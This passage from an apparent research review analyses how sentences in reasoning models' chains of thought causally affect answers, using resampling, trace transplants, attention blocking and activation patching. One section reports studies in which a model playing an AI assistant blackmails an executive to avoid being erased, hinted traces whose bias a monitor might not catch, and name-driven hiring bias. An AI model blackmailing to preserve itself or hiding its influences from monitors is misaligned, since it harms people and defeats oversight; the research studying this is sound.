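Late spikes are more troubling. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B reasoned at length while its potential stayed flat, then gave the correct answer, 80, which did not follow from anything it had written. Bachmann and colleagues treat nearly all late spikes as lucky guesses. On the easier problems in MATH-500, they found late spikes in less than 2% of each model's traces.

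The researchers also say that reasoning models go on tangents more often than other models. This is true among the Qwen models, but the two Llama models, which are not reasoning models, had more tangents than Qwen3-32B. The figures for monotone curves are also rough. With 128 rollouts, an estimate near 50% has a standard error of 4.4 points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 6.3 points. If the true potential stayed at 50% for the whole trace, the estimates would therefore still fall by more than 10 points at least once in roughly two out of three traces. The figures for tangents are more reliable because the threshold is much higher.

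The paper also proves that the potential, averaged over traces that end correctly, never falls from one token to the next. This follows from selecting successful traces, whatever the text contains, and would hold even if the model picked its method by chance, though Bachmann and colleagues connect it with the idea that a trace gradually accumulates evidence. Suppose the potential is 50% and the model is about to write one of two equally likely words, one leading to a potential of 90% and the other to 10%. The average over all traces stays at 50%. But 90% of the traces that end correctly contain the word that leads to 90%, so their average rises to 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%.

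Potential can also be high when the model has found something it could easily find again. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) compares continuing from points in a trace with starting over, using the same total number of tokens for each. Only 1 of 178 cases had a trace containing a point whose value fresh attempts could not match. So a sentence such as number 13 in the bits example can decide the outcome of its own trace, even though the model might well find an equivalent by starting again.

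### Giving one model's trace to another

If a passage raises the potential because of its content, it should help other models too. Bachmann and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen3-0.6B the beginnings of two stronger models' traces on 2025 AIME problems and letting it finish them. The first 20% of a trace was enough to improve Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy significantly, including on problems it had not solved before. Traces from both models helped, but those from Qwen3-32B, which is in the same family, helped more than those from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

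In a second test, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B received the beginning of a solution by Qwen3-235B. They also improved, but this is weaker evidence about reasoning traces because the text came from the summary that Qwen3-235B writes after its reasoning. Even the first lines of that summary could reflect a method that had already worked in the reasoning.

A more general problem is that the receiving model may simply find the answer in the text. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) separates this from real help by testing the receiving model both when it must answer immediately and when it can continue reasoning. When it had to answer immediately, the gains on AIME problems came largely from traces that already stated the answer. When it could continue, partial traces helped on all the benchmarks. Bachmann and colleagues let their models continue, and the first fifth of a trace is unlikely to contain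 the answer, so their result at 20% probably reflects real guidance. The gains from nearly complete traces are harder to interpret.

*CoT-X* (2025) also found that reasoning traces transferred better between models of the same family. Across families, DeepSeek-R1 traces helped Qwen3 models more than Qwen3 traces helped DeepSeek-R1 models.

These results also bear on encoded reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-0.6B come from different companies, so they are less likely than models of the same family to share habits of wording that carry extra information. If Qwen3-0.6B benefits from GPT-OSS-20B's trace, at least part of the useful information must be in a form that a differently trained model can use.

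### Earlier and cheaper methods

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) had already resampled text from GPT-3.5 at every token instead of every sentence. At each position, they sampled 30 continuations for every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%. They then used a statistical model to find points where the distribution of answers changed abruptly.

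Such changes appeared in 63% of the texts for a task about combining the last letters of names, 27% for grade-school word problems, and none for a task about coin flips. In one case the model had to identify an actress born on a certain date. The correct answer was the most likely one until the model wrote "Mia", the first name of a different actress. After that it nearly always gave the wrong answer. In a word problem, the most likely answer changed from $3,528 to $504 depending on whether the model opened a bracket at one point. A sentence-level method would show that the sentence mattered, but not that the change came from a punctuation mark.

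All these methods change the trace at one point at a time, so they can miss an influence that several passages share. If a number appears three times and the model uses the majority value, changing any one copy has no effect, although the model relies on all three together. Leo Gao's 2023 post *Shapley value attribution in chain of thought* addresses this problem. Gao had changed single numbers in GPT-4's traces for word problems and let the model rewrite the rest. The answer was still correct in 68% of cases, compared with 33% for GPT-3.5.

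Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. To calculate them for a trace, we blank out all the numbers and restore them one at a time. A number's Shapley value is the average change in the outcome from restoring it, taken over all possible orders. If there are three copies of a number and the outcome follows the majority, it changes when the second copy is restored. Each copy is second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

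Calculating Shapley values for n items requires testing 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁴³ for 144 sentences. Gao therefore calculated them only for the numbers in a short example, and found that the credit was more spread out in more capable models. One commenter objected that Shapley values assume the items can join in any order, while the order of a text matters. This seems a minor problem, since the method only blanks out numbers and leaves the text in sequence. Gao raises the more serious problem that a trace full of blanks is unlike anything the model normally reads.

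AttriCoT is a much cheaper method that Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) describe in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a paper for a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. It generates no new text. Instead, it removes one unit at a time, such as a sentence of the question or trace, and has the model reread everything else. It then records how much less likely each later unit has become. A linear model converts these changes into scores:

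log P(unit t) = constant + Σ bₛ × (1 if earlier unit s is present, otherwise 0)

If the method removes only one unit at a time, bₛ is the drop in log probability when unit s is missing. One forward pass (one reading of the text by the model) gives the effect of a removal on all later units, so the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of units, not the number of pairs.

Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with a method from *Thought Anchors* that blocks the model's attention to a sentence. They removed the units that each method ranked highest and measured how far the log probability of later text fell. AttriCoT scored between 3% and 19% higher on grade-school problems than the better of two versions of the other method, and it scored higher in nearly all the other comparisons. However, the test favours AttriCoT because both measure almost the same thing. The test also does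 not compare AttriCoT with resampling.

Because the later text stays fixed, AttriCoT cannot show what the model would have written instead. In the bits example, it could show that the decimal conversion depends on the plan in sentence 13, but not that most other plans would also have led to 20. It also has the majority problem, since removing one of three copies may change nothing. A second version also removes some pairs of units, but this improved the results only slightly.

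### What resampling costs

Full resampling of an average trace from *Thought Anchors* needs about 144 starting points. The rollouts that keep one sentence start at the same place as those that remove the next, so each set serves for two comparisons. If a rollout brings the trace to about its original length, it adds on average half of the 4,208 tokens:

144 × 100 × 2,104 ≈ 30 million tokens

That is about 7,200 times the length of the trace itself. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues paid about $2 per million tokens for GPT-3.5, and at that price one trace would cost about $60 and all 20 about $1,200. Resampling at every token would take far more tokens, about 266 million for the same trace with 30 rollouts and only one alternative at each position.

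AttriCoT would need about 144 passes over 4,208 tokens, or roughly 600,000 tokens, plus a few passes for the question. That is a fiftieth of the tokens resampling needs, and reading a token also takes less computing time than generating one.

Resampling takes fewer tokens if it starts from fewer points in the trace, and Bachmann and colleagues use only 15 to 50. With 15 points, a trace of this length would need about 4 million tokens, but the result would show only which passage mattered, not which sentence.

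Another option is to pool results from neighbouring points. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) resampled traces from two 8-billion-parameter models 200 times at each point. With that many rollouts, the share of each answer stays nearly constant over long stretches and jumps at a few forks. Most of the smaller fluctuations seen with 20 or 30 rollouts are sampling noise. The researchers therefore locate the jumps and average the results between them. For a reasoning model resampled at every sentence, this made 30 rollouts about as accurate as 93. But averaging was slightly worse than using the raw data at the largest jumps, which researchers most want to find.

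### Noise, similarity and the choice of problems

Even with 100 rollouts per set, the score for a single sentence is uncertain. After the filter, a typical comparison uses only about 50 of the rollouts without the sentence. Sometimes fewer than ten remain, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that such scores are unreliable. KL divergence adds a bias because it is never negative, so chance can only raise the score of a sentence that has no effect. On a question with two possible answers, the average score of such a sentence is approximately:

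½ × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) nats

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of rollouts in the two sets. With 50 and 100 rollouts this is only 0.015, but with 5 and 100 it is 0.105. The highest of 144 scores is also probably high partly by luck. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which uses 50 rollouts per step, is more cautious when it classifies the shape of a trace. It counts the chance of a correct answer as high only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above one half, which requires at least 32 correct rollouts out of 50.

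Noise alone probably does not explain why planning scored higher than calculation. Calculations have fewer replacements that count as different, so the bias should have raised their scores the most.

The similarity filter could instead have understated the importance of calculations. An embedding model may rate two calculations as nearly identical when they differ only in the result. If so, the filter discards the rollouts in which the reasoning model made an arithmetic mistake, and with them much of the evidence that the calculation matters. Repeating the analysis with other thresholds, or with a filter that compares numbers separately, would show how much this affects the ranking.

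The results are further limited because Bogdan and colleagues used only ten mathematics problems and two small models that had learned to reason by imitating a larger one. They also had to choose problems that the models sometimes got wrong. If a model always reaches the same answer, both distributions are identical and every sentence scores zero, even if the model could not have solved the problem without writing out its reasoning. On problems like the bits question, much depends on whether the model chooses the right method, so planning sentences are unusually likely to matter. The ranking could be quite different on a long but routine calculation, where the method is obvious and the only risk is a slip.

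## Testing stated reasons and unstated influences

Resampling also works on decisions that have no right answer. An experimenter can delete one of the reasons a model gives for a decision, let the model continue writing, and see whether the decision changes. Macar and colleagues did this with a case of blackmail. They also studied influences that a trace doesn't mention, such as a hint in the prompt or the name on a résumé.

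### Deleting a reason for blackmail

The scenario comes from earlier research at Anthropic. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a consulting firm, and reads the company's email at 4:53 p.m. It learns from the emails that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, will erase Alex at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. In some runs the model threatens to expose the affair unless Johnson calls off the erasure. Its trace may contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which a reader would naturally take as the motive.

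Macar and colleagues tested four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. For each model, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. A language model judged how each rollout ended and sorted the sentences by function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage over someone, planning, or self-preservation.

Ordinary counterfactual importance was roughly equal for all these functions, probably because deleted ideas reappear. The emails about the affair are still in the prompt, so a model that loses a sentence about leverage can use them to write a similar sentence later. Deleting the idea once may therefore change only where it appears.

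The researchers therefore measure a sentence's resilience:

1. Delete the sentence and let the model continue from there.
2. Search the whole continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one.
3. If it is close enough, add one to the count, delete that sentence too, and continue from the new position.
4. Stop when nothing in the continuation is close enough, or when the count reaches a set maximum.

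They then calculate a stricter importance score, "counterfactual++ importance", from only those rollouts in which the idea never returns. In the notation used for counterfactual importance:

importance++(Sᵢ) = KL( p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) )

In all four models, self-preservation sentences were the easiest to remove. They disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their importance on the stricter measure was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Planning sentences scored higher. If about half of the rollouts end in blackmail, a score of 0.001 corresponds to a change of about two percentage points in the blackmail rate, and 0.003 to about four.

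These scores look too low, because chance alone should produce an average of about 0.01 with 100 rollouts in each set and two uncertain outcomes. Unless the researchers pooled rollouts before calculating the scores, nearly all the rollouts in many comparisons probably ended the same way, which would leave little for any sentence to change. The ranking of the sentences is therefore more informative than their scores.

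But the ranking favours planning sentences by construction. A rollout that ends in blackmail almost has to contain a plan for it, so filtering out rollouts with such a plan removes nearly all the blackmail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of 100 rollouts state a plan for blackmail and carry it out, while the other 30 do neither. The filter keeps only those 30, so the blackmail rate falls to zero. The planning sentence then gets a very high score, even if the outcome was settled long before the model wrote it.

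The result for self-preservation is more robust. If models that blackmail usually talk about survival, the same bias should have raised the self-preservation score too. The labelling instructions should have raised it further, because they counted plans that emphasise survival as self-preservation. In a separate test, adding self-preservation sentences to the traces also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate.

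### A sentence and a motive

This result is far from showing that self-preservation did not motivate the blackmail. Every rollout still starts from emails that announce the erasure. A typical planning sentence also proposes to threaten Johnson "unless he cancels the wipe". That plan already aims to keep Alex running, so deleting the statement about survival does not remove the aim.

The weak effect of self-preservation sentences is evidence against a self-preservation motive if the model has to write down its goals in order to use them. Macar and colleagues argue that it does when working through a complicated situation, but a goal this simple, with the threat spelled out in the prompt, may not need writing down. In their discussion, they call the result a null finding and say that it isn't definitive. Their abstract for ICLR 2026, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper,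 states more firmly that self-preservation sentences are "not a meaningful driver of blackmail". The evidence supports the more cautious wording of the preprint's abstract, which has only "suggesting".

Changing the prompt tests motives more directly. In the blackmail scenario, an experimenter could remove mentions of the planned erasure from the emails and see whether the model still makes threats. *Model Incrimination* recommends reading the trace for possible motives, then testing them by changing the environment.

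*Why did my model do that?* applies a similar test to Kimi K2.5, an open model that often blew the whistle in a scenario about a funding email. When the model justified its actions, it endorsed many motives at once. Removing the ethical content from the scenario changed its behaviour the most, but ethics was not the motive it cited most often, so counting stated reasons would have ranked the causes incorrectly.

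### Inserted and self-generated sentences

Macar and colleagues also tried to prevent blackmail by adding a sentence to the trace. The sentence expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, considered consequences, suggested an alternative, called for a pause or questioned the plan. They ran the same test on whistleblowing, where the model reports the misconduct to someone else.

Some of the added sentences were off-policy, meaning the researchers wrote them by hand or took them from another trace by the same model or a different one. For the on-policy version, they had the model generate possible next sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

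The table shows what happened in the text immediately around the added sentence. "Acknowledged" means the model responded to the sentence but kept its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Acknowledged | Plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Acknowledged | Plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 3.8% | 70.5% |
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 7.5% | 78.5% |
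| Same model, other trace | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 4.5% | 77.8% |
| Generated at that point | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |

The effects on the final decision differed much more. Off-policy sentences mostly had little effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing, while self-generated sentences had larger effects, lowering the rate by up to 100% for some types of sentence.

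In the blackmail scenario, off-policy sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as self-generated ones, but they rarely changed the outcome. Many of those changes of plan must have been temporary, or led to blackmail by another route. In one published example, the researchers insert "But wait, is this really the right approach?" while the model is thinking about Johnson's passcode. The model then considers exploiting his affair instead.

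### Why self-generated sentences might work better

A transformer computes its internal values from the tokens in its context and keeps no separate record of who wrote them. If an experimenter inserted the exact sentence the model would have produced, at the same point, the model would continue in the same way. The advantage of self-generated sentences must therefore come from their content or position.

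Macar and colleagues favour the explanation that self-generated sentences fit their context better than handwritten ones. Their examples include the self-generated sentence "However, that's speculative", which responds to the idea just before it. The handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could appear almost anywhere, and a model can easily ignore it.

Self-generated and handwritten sentences may also be inserted at different points in the trace. If a model would generate a sentence of doubt at some point only once in a thousand attempts, a normal batch will contain no suitable candidate. The self-generated sentences may therefore come mainly from points where the model was already close to undecided and its decision was easy to change, whereas a handwritten sentence can go anywhere. In the published examples, the self-generated "However, that's speculative" follows the far-fetched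 idea that Johnson's lover might have his passcode because she has his tie, while most of the off-policy examples follow a plain statement about who can start the erasure.

The researchers first used the five most influential positions in each trace, then got similar results at random positions. Using random positions doesn't remove the problem, because the model still has to produce a suitable sentence at whichever position they choose. A fairer comparison would insert the off-policy sentences only where the model also generated a matching sentence, and measure both against ordinary rollouts from the same points.

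In another control, an AI agent wrote sentences while it could see the probability the model assigned to each word. These sentences were still less effective than those the model generated itself, so probable wording alone does not seem to be enough to match their effect. The experiment does not separate the effect of fit from the effect of place.

Part of the pattern reversed on mathematics problems. Models ignored 32.3% of the self-generated sentences but 9.2% of the handwritten ones, and the handwritten ones changed the plan more often (64.7% versus 55.1%). Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Most of the planted-error experiments used mathematics or similar problems, so the weak effect of foreign sentences on blackmail is not a good reason to dismiss those experiments.

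### Whether models notice text they did not write

On slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues suggest that a model overrides foreign text because it treats the text as "not me" or "not relevant". Later experiments better support the second explanation.

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, altered half of the traces they gave to four large open models. They warned the models that someone might have changed the text and asked whether anyone had. Accuracy was modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, and often not clearly above it, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of a trace or replaced all of it with another model's. In early tests without the warning, accuracy was at chance.

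The models were no better at detecting changes to their own traces than to other models' traces. They did better at locating an irrelevant step when the researchers told them there was one. On general exam questions, they found it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, compared with a few per cent for a paraphrased or missing step. The models apparently notice much more easily that text is irrelevant than that someone else wrote it. Napa and colleagues could not test leading closed models because their developers do not let outsiders write into a trace.

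A model might still react to foreign text without reporting it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the uncertainty of a model's next-token predictions as entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) × ln p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Entropy is zero when a model is certain of the next token. Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and then each model read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats among models with about 70 billion parameters and close to zero in the smallest models.

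G. and Lindsey trace part of this effect to an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was. When they changed this signal, the entropy of the model's predictions changed too. A foreign sentence could therefore make the following text less predictable even if the model doesn't identify the sentence as foreign. They also found that models can report foreign text when asked, which seems to conflict with Napa and colleagues' results. But G. and Lindsey studied ordinary chat replies rather than reasoning traces, and found that these reports rely on a different internal mechanism from the change in entropy.

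Authorship made little difference in a simpler test. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) added a wrong final answer to otherwise correct reasoning and gave the result to Qwen2.5-3B. The model adopted the wrong answer 69% of the time after its own reasoning and 63% of the time after reasoning written in advance, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The wrong answer came from outside the model in both conditions, so the test shows only that the model was no more likely to reject it when the preceding reasoning was its own.

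An experiment that records only final answers can miss some effects of an insertion, which may make the model reason for longer without changing its answer. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that neutral or misleading insertions could more than triple the length of a trace, and it identifies expressions of doubt as central to how models recover.

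### Moving a hinted trace to an unhinted prompt

To study influences that a trace does not mention, Macar and colleagues used the experiment described earlier in which a professor favours a wrong option. They call the method transplant resampling. For the first i sentences of a hinted trace cₕ, a question x without the hint, and the hinted option X:

influence carried by the text = p(X | x, first i sentences of cₕ) − p(X | x)

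This is the indirect effect of the hint up to sentence i. The researchers used the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from *Thought Anchors*. The shape of the curve can help distinguish several explanations. If the hint had produced obviously bad reasoning, a model without the hint should quickly backtrack, and the curve would stay low. If one sentence had introduced the answer, the curve would jump at that sentence.

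Across the 40 questions, the curves usually rose gradually. Hinted traces also contained the word "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that the hint made the model less likely to stop and reconsider. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They argue that the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to backtrack, and that these biases add up. On this account, the model does reason, but the hint biases its reasoning from the start, so a monitor looking for a single false statement might find none.

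They contrast this with post-hoc reasoning, citing as support that such hints leave the answer unchanged more than 80% of the time. That is weak evidence about the traces they selected, because in those traces the model did give the hinted answer. The transplant is better evidence that the text itself matters.

It is less clear how much of that text the hint caused. The researchers chose traces that ended in the hinted answer, but the model sometimes gives that answer without a hint. If it did so 30% of the time without the hint and 60% with it, up to half of the chosen traces might have ended there anyway. To check, an experimenter could transplant unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answer. If their curves rose just as gradually, the shape would reflect how the model normally arrives at an answer. The drop in "Wait" avoids this problem because it was measured across the full set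 of traces, though shorter traces could explain part of it.

### Repeating the transplant

A blog post, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, repeats the experiment by giving the 14B model's traces to two smaller models. It also tests the 14B model's correct, unhinted traces. The table shows how often each model chose the answer that the trace favoured.

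| Model that continues | Type of trace | With no trace | With the full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 14B model | hinted | 30% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | hinted | 30% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | correct | 33% | 91% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | hinted | 30% | 77% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | correct | 36% | 84% |

The biased text clearly influenced other models too, but correct traces influenced them about as much, so the transplant partly measures how readily a model continues any argument it is given. The figures for full traces also include the effect of any conclusion at the end of the trace, which a model can copy.

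Qwen3-1.7B resisted some hinted traces, apparently because they led to answers it rarely chose by itself rather than because it recognised the bias. On seven of 35 questions, it followed the correct trace about 98% of the time and the hinted one only about 15%. It almost never chose the hinted answer to these questions by itself. On six others, it followed the hinted trace and resisted the correct one, and it had rarely chosen the correct answer by itself. The post also found that the original data contained 47 entries but only 38 different questions, so the sample in *Thought Branches* is probably a little smaller than it looks.

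In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) used the same method to compare two kinds of misleading text. An evidence cue is an invented clinical claim that supports a wrong option, while an answer cue only asserts that the option is right. For each kind, they selected 20 traces in which the same 14B model gave the wrong answer without mentioning the cue. They cut each trace every four sentences and sampled 30 continuations per cut.

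The typical trace reached a 50% chance of the wrong answer about 35% of the way through with evidence cues, but only after 72% with answer cues. Invented evidence seems to shape the reasoning from early on, whereas an asserted answer has its main effect near the end. The late effect of answer cues fits less well with a bias that builds up steadily, although the professor's hint in *Thought Branches* was also an answer cue.

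As Linzmayer and Elhadad point out, they did not transplant traces written without a cue, so part of the late rise may show only that the model commits to its answers late. That should apply to both kinds of cue, so it does not easily explain the difference between them. But the two sets came from different questions, and the selection was noisy. The researchers kept questions on which the cue raised the rate of the wrong answer by more than 20 percentage points, based on ten samples with the cue and ten without, and chance alone can easily produce a difference of that size.

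Transplanting also misses any influence the hint continues to have while the model writes, because the new prompt no longer contains the hint. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, measured that influence by keeping the response fixed and changing the prompt. At each point in the response, they compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without a suggestion in the prompt that the author of an ethical dilemma was in the wrong.

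The suggestion lowered a small Gemma model's accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% and a distilled DeepSeek model's from 72.3% to 62.5%. Among 500 responses from each model, a keyword search followed by manual checks found at least 4 in which Gemma acknowledged the suggestion and 113 in which DeepSeek did. Much of the influence passed through the models' internal values at the question and at spaces, line breaks or punctuation. The suggestion also affected the wording. When the researchers counteracted it in one example, Gemma became more likely to write that it would "determine" whether the author was wrong, and less likely to write that it would "choose". This fits the idea that a suggestion nudges many small word choices.

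### Names on a résumé

A name on a job application can influence a decision in the same way, and models almost never mention it in their traces. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. They took eight résumés on which the model's answers varied and made four versions of each, changing only the name to suggest a Black man, a Black woman, a White man or a White woman.

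To keep the cost down, the researchers generated 500 traces for each résumé and name, 16,000 in total, but only one new rollout from each sentence. A single yes or no reveals almost nothing about one sentence, but similar sentences recur in many traces. For each résumé, the researchers replaced names and pronouns with neutral words and grouped the sentences by meaning into 32 clusters. The effect of a cluster C is an average over all its sentences:

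effect(C) = average of [ p(yes | trace up to and including the sentence) − p(yes | trace before the sentence) ]

Sentences that restated the task, such as "But the question is whether he should be interviewed", had the most consistent effect. They raised the chance of an interview for all eight résumés, by up to 7.5 percentage points. Macar and colleagues suggest that the model applies a lower standard after these sentences because they make clear that it is not making the final hiring decision. Sentences about irrelevant facts could lower the chance of an interview, as when noting that one candidate spoke English and Spanish reduced it by 5.9 points.

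Many of the other effects are only one or two points, close to the noise. If a cluster supplies one sentence to each of a résumé's 2,000 traces, its effect has a standard error of up to about 1.6 points. Noise may explain an inconsistency in the results. Macar and colleagues write that calling a candidate overqualified strongly encourages a rejection, and "So maybe he's too senior" lowers one candidate's chance. But "So maybe he's overqualified" is among the sentences that raise the chance most for four of the eight résumés, by 1.0 to 1.3 points.

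To test how names affected the decision, the researchers compared how often each cluster appeared for Black women and White men. Clusters that raised the chance of an interview tended to appear more often for Black women. The correlation was weak (r = 0.25), so a cluster's effect explains only about 6% of the variation in how its frequency differed between the two groups, but the direction matches the bias that earlier research had found in the model's decisions. This can happen without any false or prejudiced sentence if the model selects different true facts about the same career, and a reader who sees only one trace has nothing to compare it with.

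A separate regression estimated that the presence or absence of these sentences accounts for 77.5% of the name's effect, on average. The effect through these sentences was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. The 77.5% figure is probably too high, because the regression did not use resampling and cannot distinguish a sentence that changes the decision from one that reports it. Macar and colleagues give the example of "Therefore, the answer is no", which precedes a rejection 99% of the time but has almost no causal effect. If sentences like this are among the clusters, they will seem to explain nearly the whole decision. A better estimate would include only sentences that describe the candidate or the job.

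## Disturbing the model's activations

Most of the methods so far change the text of a trace and check the effect on the answer. An experimenter can also keep the text and change the model's activations. Each layer produces one activation, a list of numbers, for each token, and the computation at later tokens can use information from earlier ones only through these activations. A trace can therefore affect the answer only through the activations at its own positions, and disturbing them tests whether the answer depends on them. This method avoids adding an odd sentence that the model might treat as irrelevant, although it may produce unusual activations instead.

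### Attention heads that focus on a few sentences

Transformers read earlier activations through attention, which runs in many parallel units, or heads. For each token, a head distributes weights over the tokens up to that point, and the weights add up to one. The 14-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model in *Thought Anchors* has 1,920 heads, 40 in each of its 48 layers. Bogdan and colleagues searched them for "receiver heads", which concentrate on a few earlier sentences:

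1. For each head, average the attention weights between the tokens of every pair of sentences.
2. For each sentence, average the attention it receives from later sentences, leaving out its nearest neighbours.
3. Calculate the kurtosis of these averages, which is high when a few values stand far above the rest.
4. Average the result over the 20 traces and pick the heads with the highest values.

For a set of values x, kurtosis is:

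kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ ÷ (average of (x − mean)²)²

The kurtosis would be about 98 if one sentence in 100 received all the attention, and 1 if half the sentences shared it equally.

Heads' kurtosis scores on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with their scores on the other half, so focusing on a few sentences is a fairly stable property of a head. The 16 heads with the highest scores also tended to focus on the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. But the average was 0.45 for randomly chosen heads, so much of that agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

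Sentences that planned, expressed doubt or checked earlier work received the most attention from these heads, and calculations received little. This partly matches the ranking from resampling, but sentences that checked earlier work had low counterfactual importance.

A model can attend to a sentence without using it, so Bogdan and colleagues also switched off receiver heads. They measured the model's accuracy on 32 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each. As a control, they switched off the same number of other heads in each layer.

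| Heads switched off | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| none | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Switching off 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. The two kinds differed significantly only at 512 heads, more than a quarter of the total (p = 0.02). At that number the control had lost 27 points too, so the model was badly damaged in both cases. Receiver heads are apparently more useful than average, but the experiment does not show that they are useful because they focus on certain sentences.

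The scores also depend on a sentence's position in the trace. Late sentences share attention with more earlier sentences, which lowers their scores, but they are also closer on average to the sentences that attend to them, which raises their scores. The researchers found no sign that this had distorted their results, though their only correction was to leave out nearby sentences.

### Blocking access to one sentence

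Attention suppression tests a sentence's influence more directly. The experimenter stops every head in every layer from reading one sentence, keeps the text as it was, and has the model reread the trace. The effect of sentence i on a later sentence j is:

effect(i → j) = average, over the tokens of j, of the logarithm of the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with i blocked and its normal predictions

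Because the later text stays fixed, this should come closer to a sentence's direct effect than resampling does.

The trace about the number of bits in 66666 shows the difference. Sentence 12, which first mentions a possible leading zero, has a strong direct effect on sentence 66, where the model uses that idea to explain why its two answers disagree. Sentence 13, which proposes converting to decimal, has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace, but none of the five long-range links that Bogdan and colleagues highlight starts there. That makes sense, because once the model has written out the conversion, it can use the results in later sentences without going back to the plan.

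To check the method, the researchers compared its scores for pairs of sentences with those from resampling. The rank correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces and averaged 0.20 across all pairs and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Squaring these averages gives the share of variation in one method's ranking that the other's accounts for, which is only about 4% across all pairs and 12% for nearby sentences.

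This is enough to conclude that the methods detect something in common, since unrelated scores would very rarely agree in 19 traces out of 20. But the correlation is far too weak for one method to replace the other on a particular pair of sentences. Some of the disagreement is expected, because one method measures direct effects and the other measures total effects. Noise also lowers the correlation, though probably not by enough to hide a strong one. If half of the variation in the resampling scores were noise, a measured correlation of 0.20 would rise to only about 0.28 (0.20 ÷ √0.5) once the noise was removed.

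Even if both methods give nearby sentences higher scores, that is unlikely to fully explain the correlation between them. The correlation rose when the researchers looked only at nearby pairs, which removes most of the variation in distance.

### Replacing the activations at the trace

Activation patching replaces a model's activations in one run with those from another. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, use it to test whether an answer depends on the positions where the reasoning sits. They run a model on a prompt with reasoning text and on the same question without it. Then they copy activations from the run without reasoning into the other run, one layer at a time, and measure how far the log probability of a reference answer falls:

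- trace drop = max(0, ln P(answer) − ln P(answer after patching the trace positions))
- control drop = the same for equally many random positions outside the trace, averaged over several draws
- mediation index = max(0, trace drop − control drop) ÷ (trace drop + control drop)

The index runs from 0 to 1. To limit noise, the researchers set it to zero when the two drops add up to less than 0.0001, and they never divide by less than 0.001. If patching the trace causes a drop of 0.6 nats and the control causes a drop of 0.2, the index is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. The index can be high even when the effect is negligible. Drops of 0.006 and 0.002 also give 0.5, although each lowers the answer's probability by less than 1%.

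The table shows results for seven of the eleven models on 20 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Model | Average index | Layers with an index above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.123 | all 32 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.082 | 20 of 32, including 21–31 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.056 | 0–8 and 26–27 of 28 |
| DialoGPT-large | 0.014 | 0–2 of 36 |
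| phi-4 | 0.007 | 3–5 and 38 of 40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.001 | 33 of 36 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | none of 36 |

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that reliance on the trace is usually concentrated in a narrow band of layers, and that training for reasoning increases this reliance more than model size does. They cite Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which scores far higher than phi-4, a model nearly four times as large.

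The index differed sharply between the other two tasks. It never exceeded 0.01 on ten questions from TruthfulQA. The researchers tested 20 grade-school word problems with DialoGPT-large, an old chat model, and the index ranged from 0 to 0.87, with an average of 0.37. They report that the index tends to be higher on problems that need more computation.

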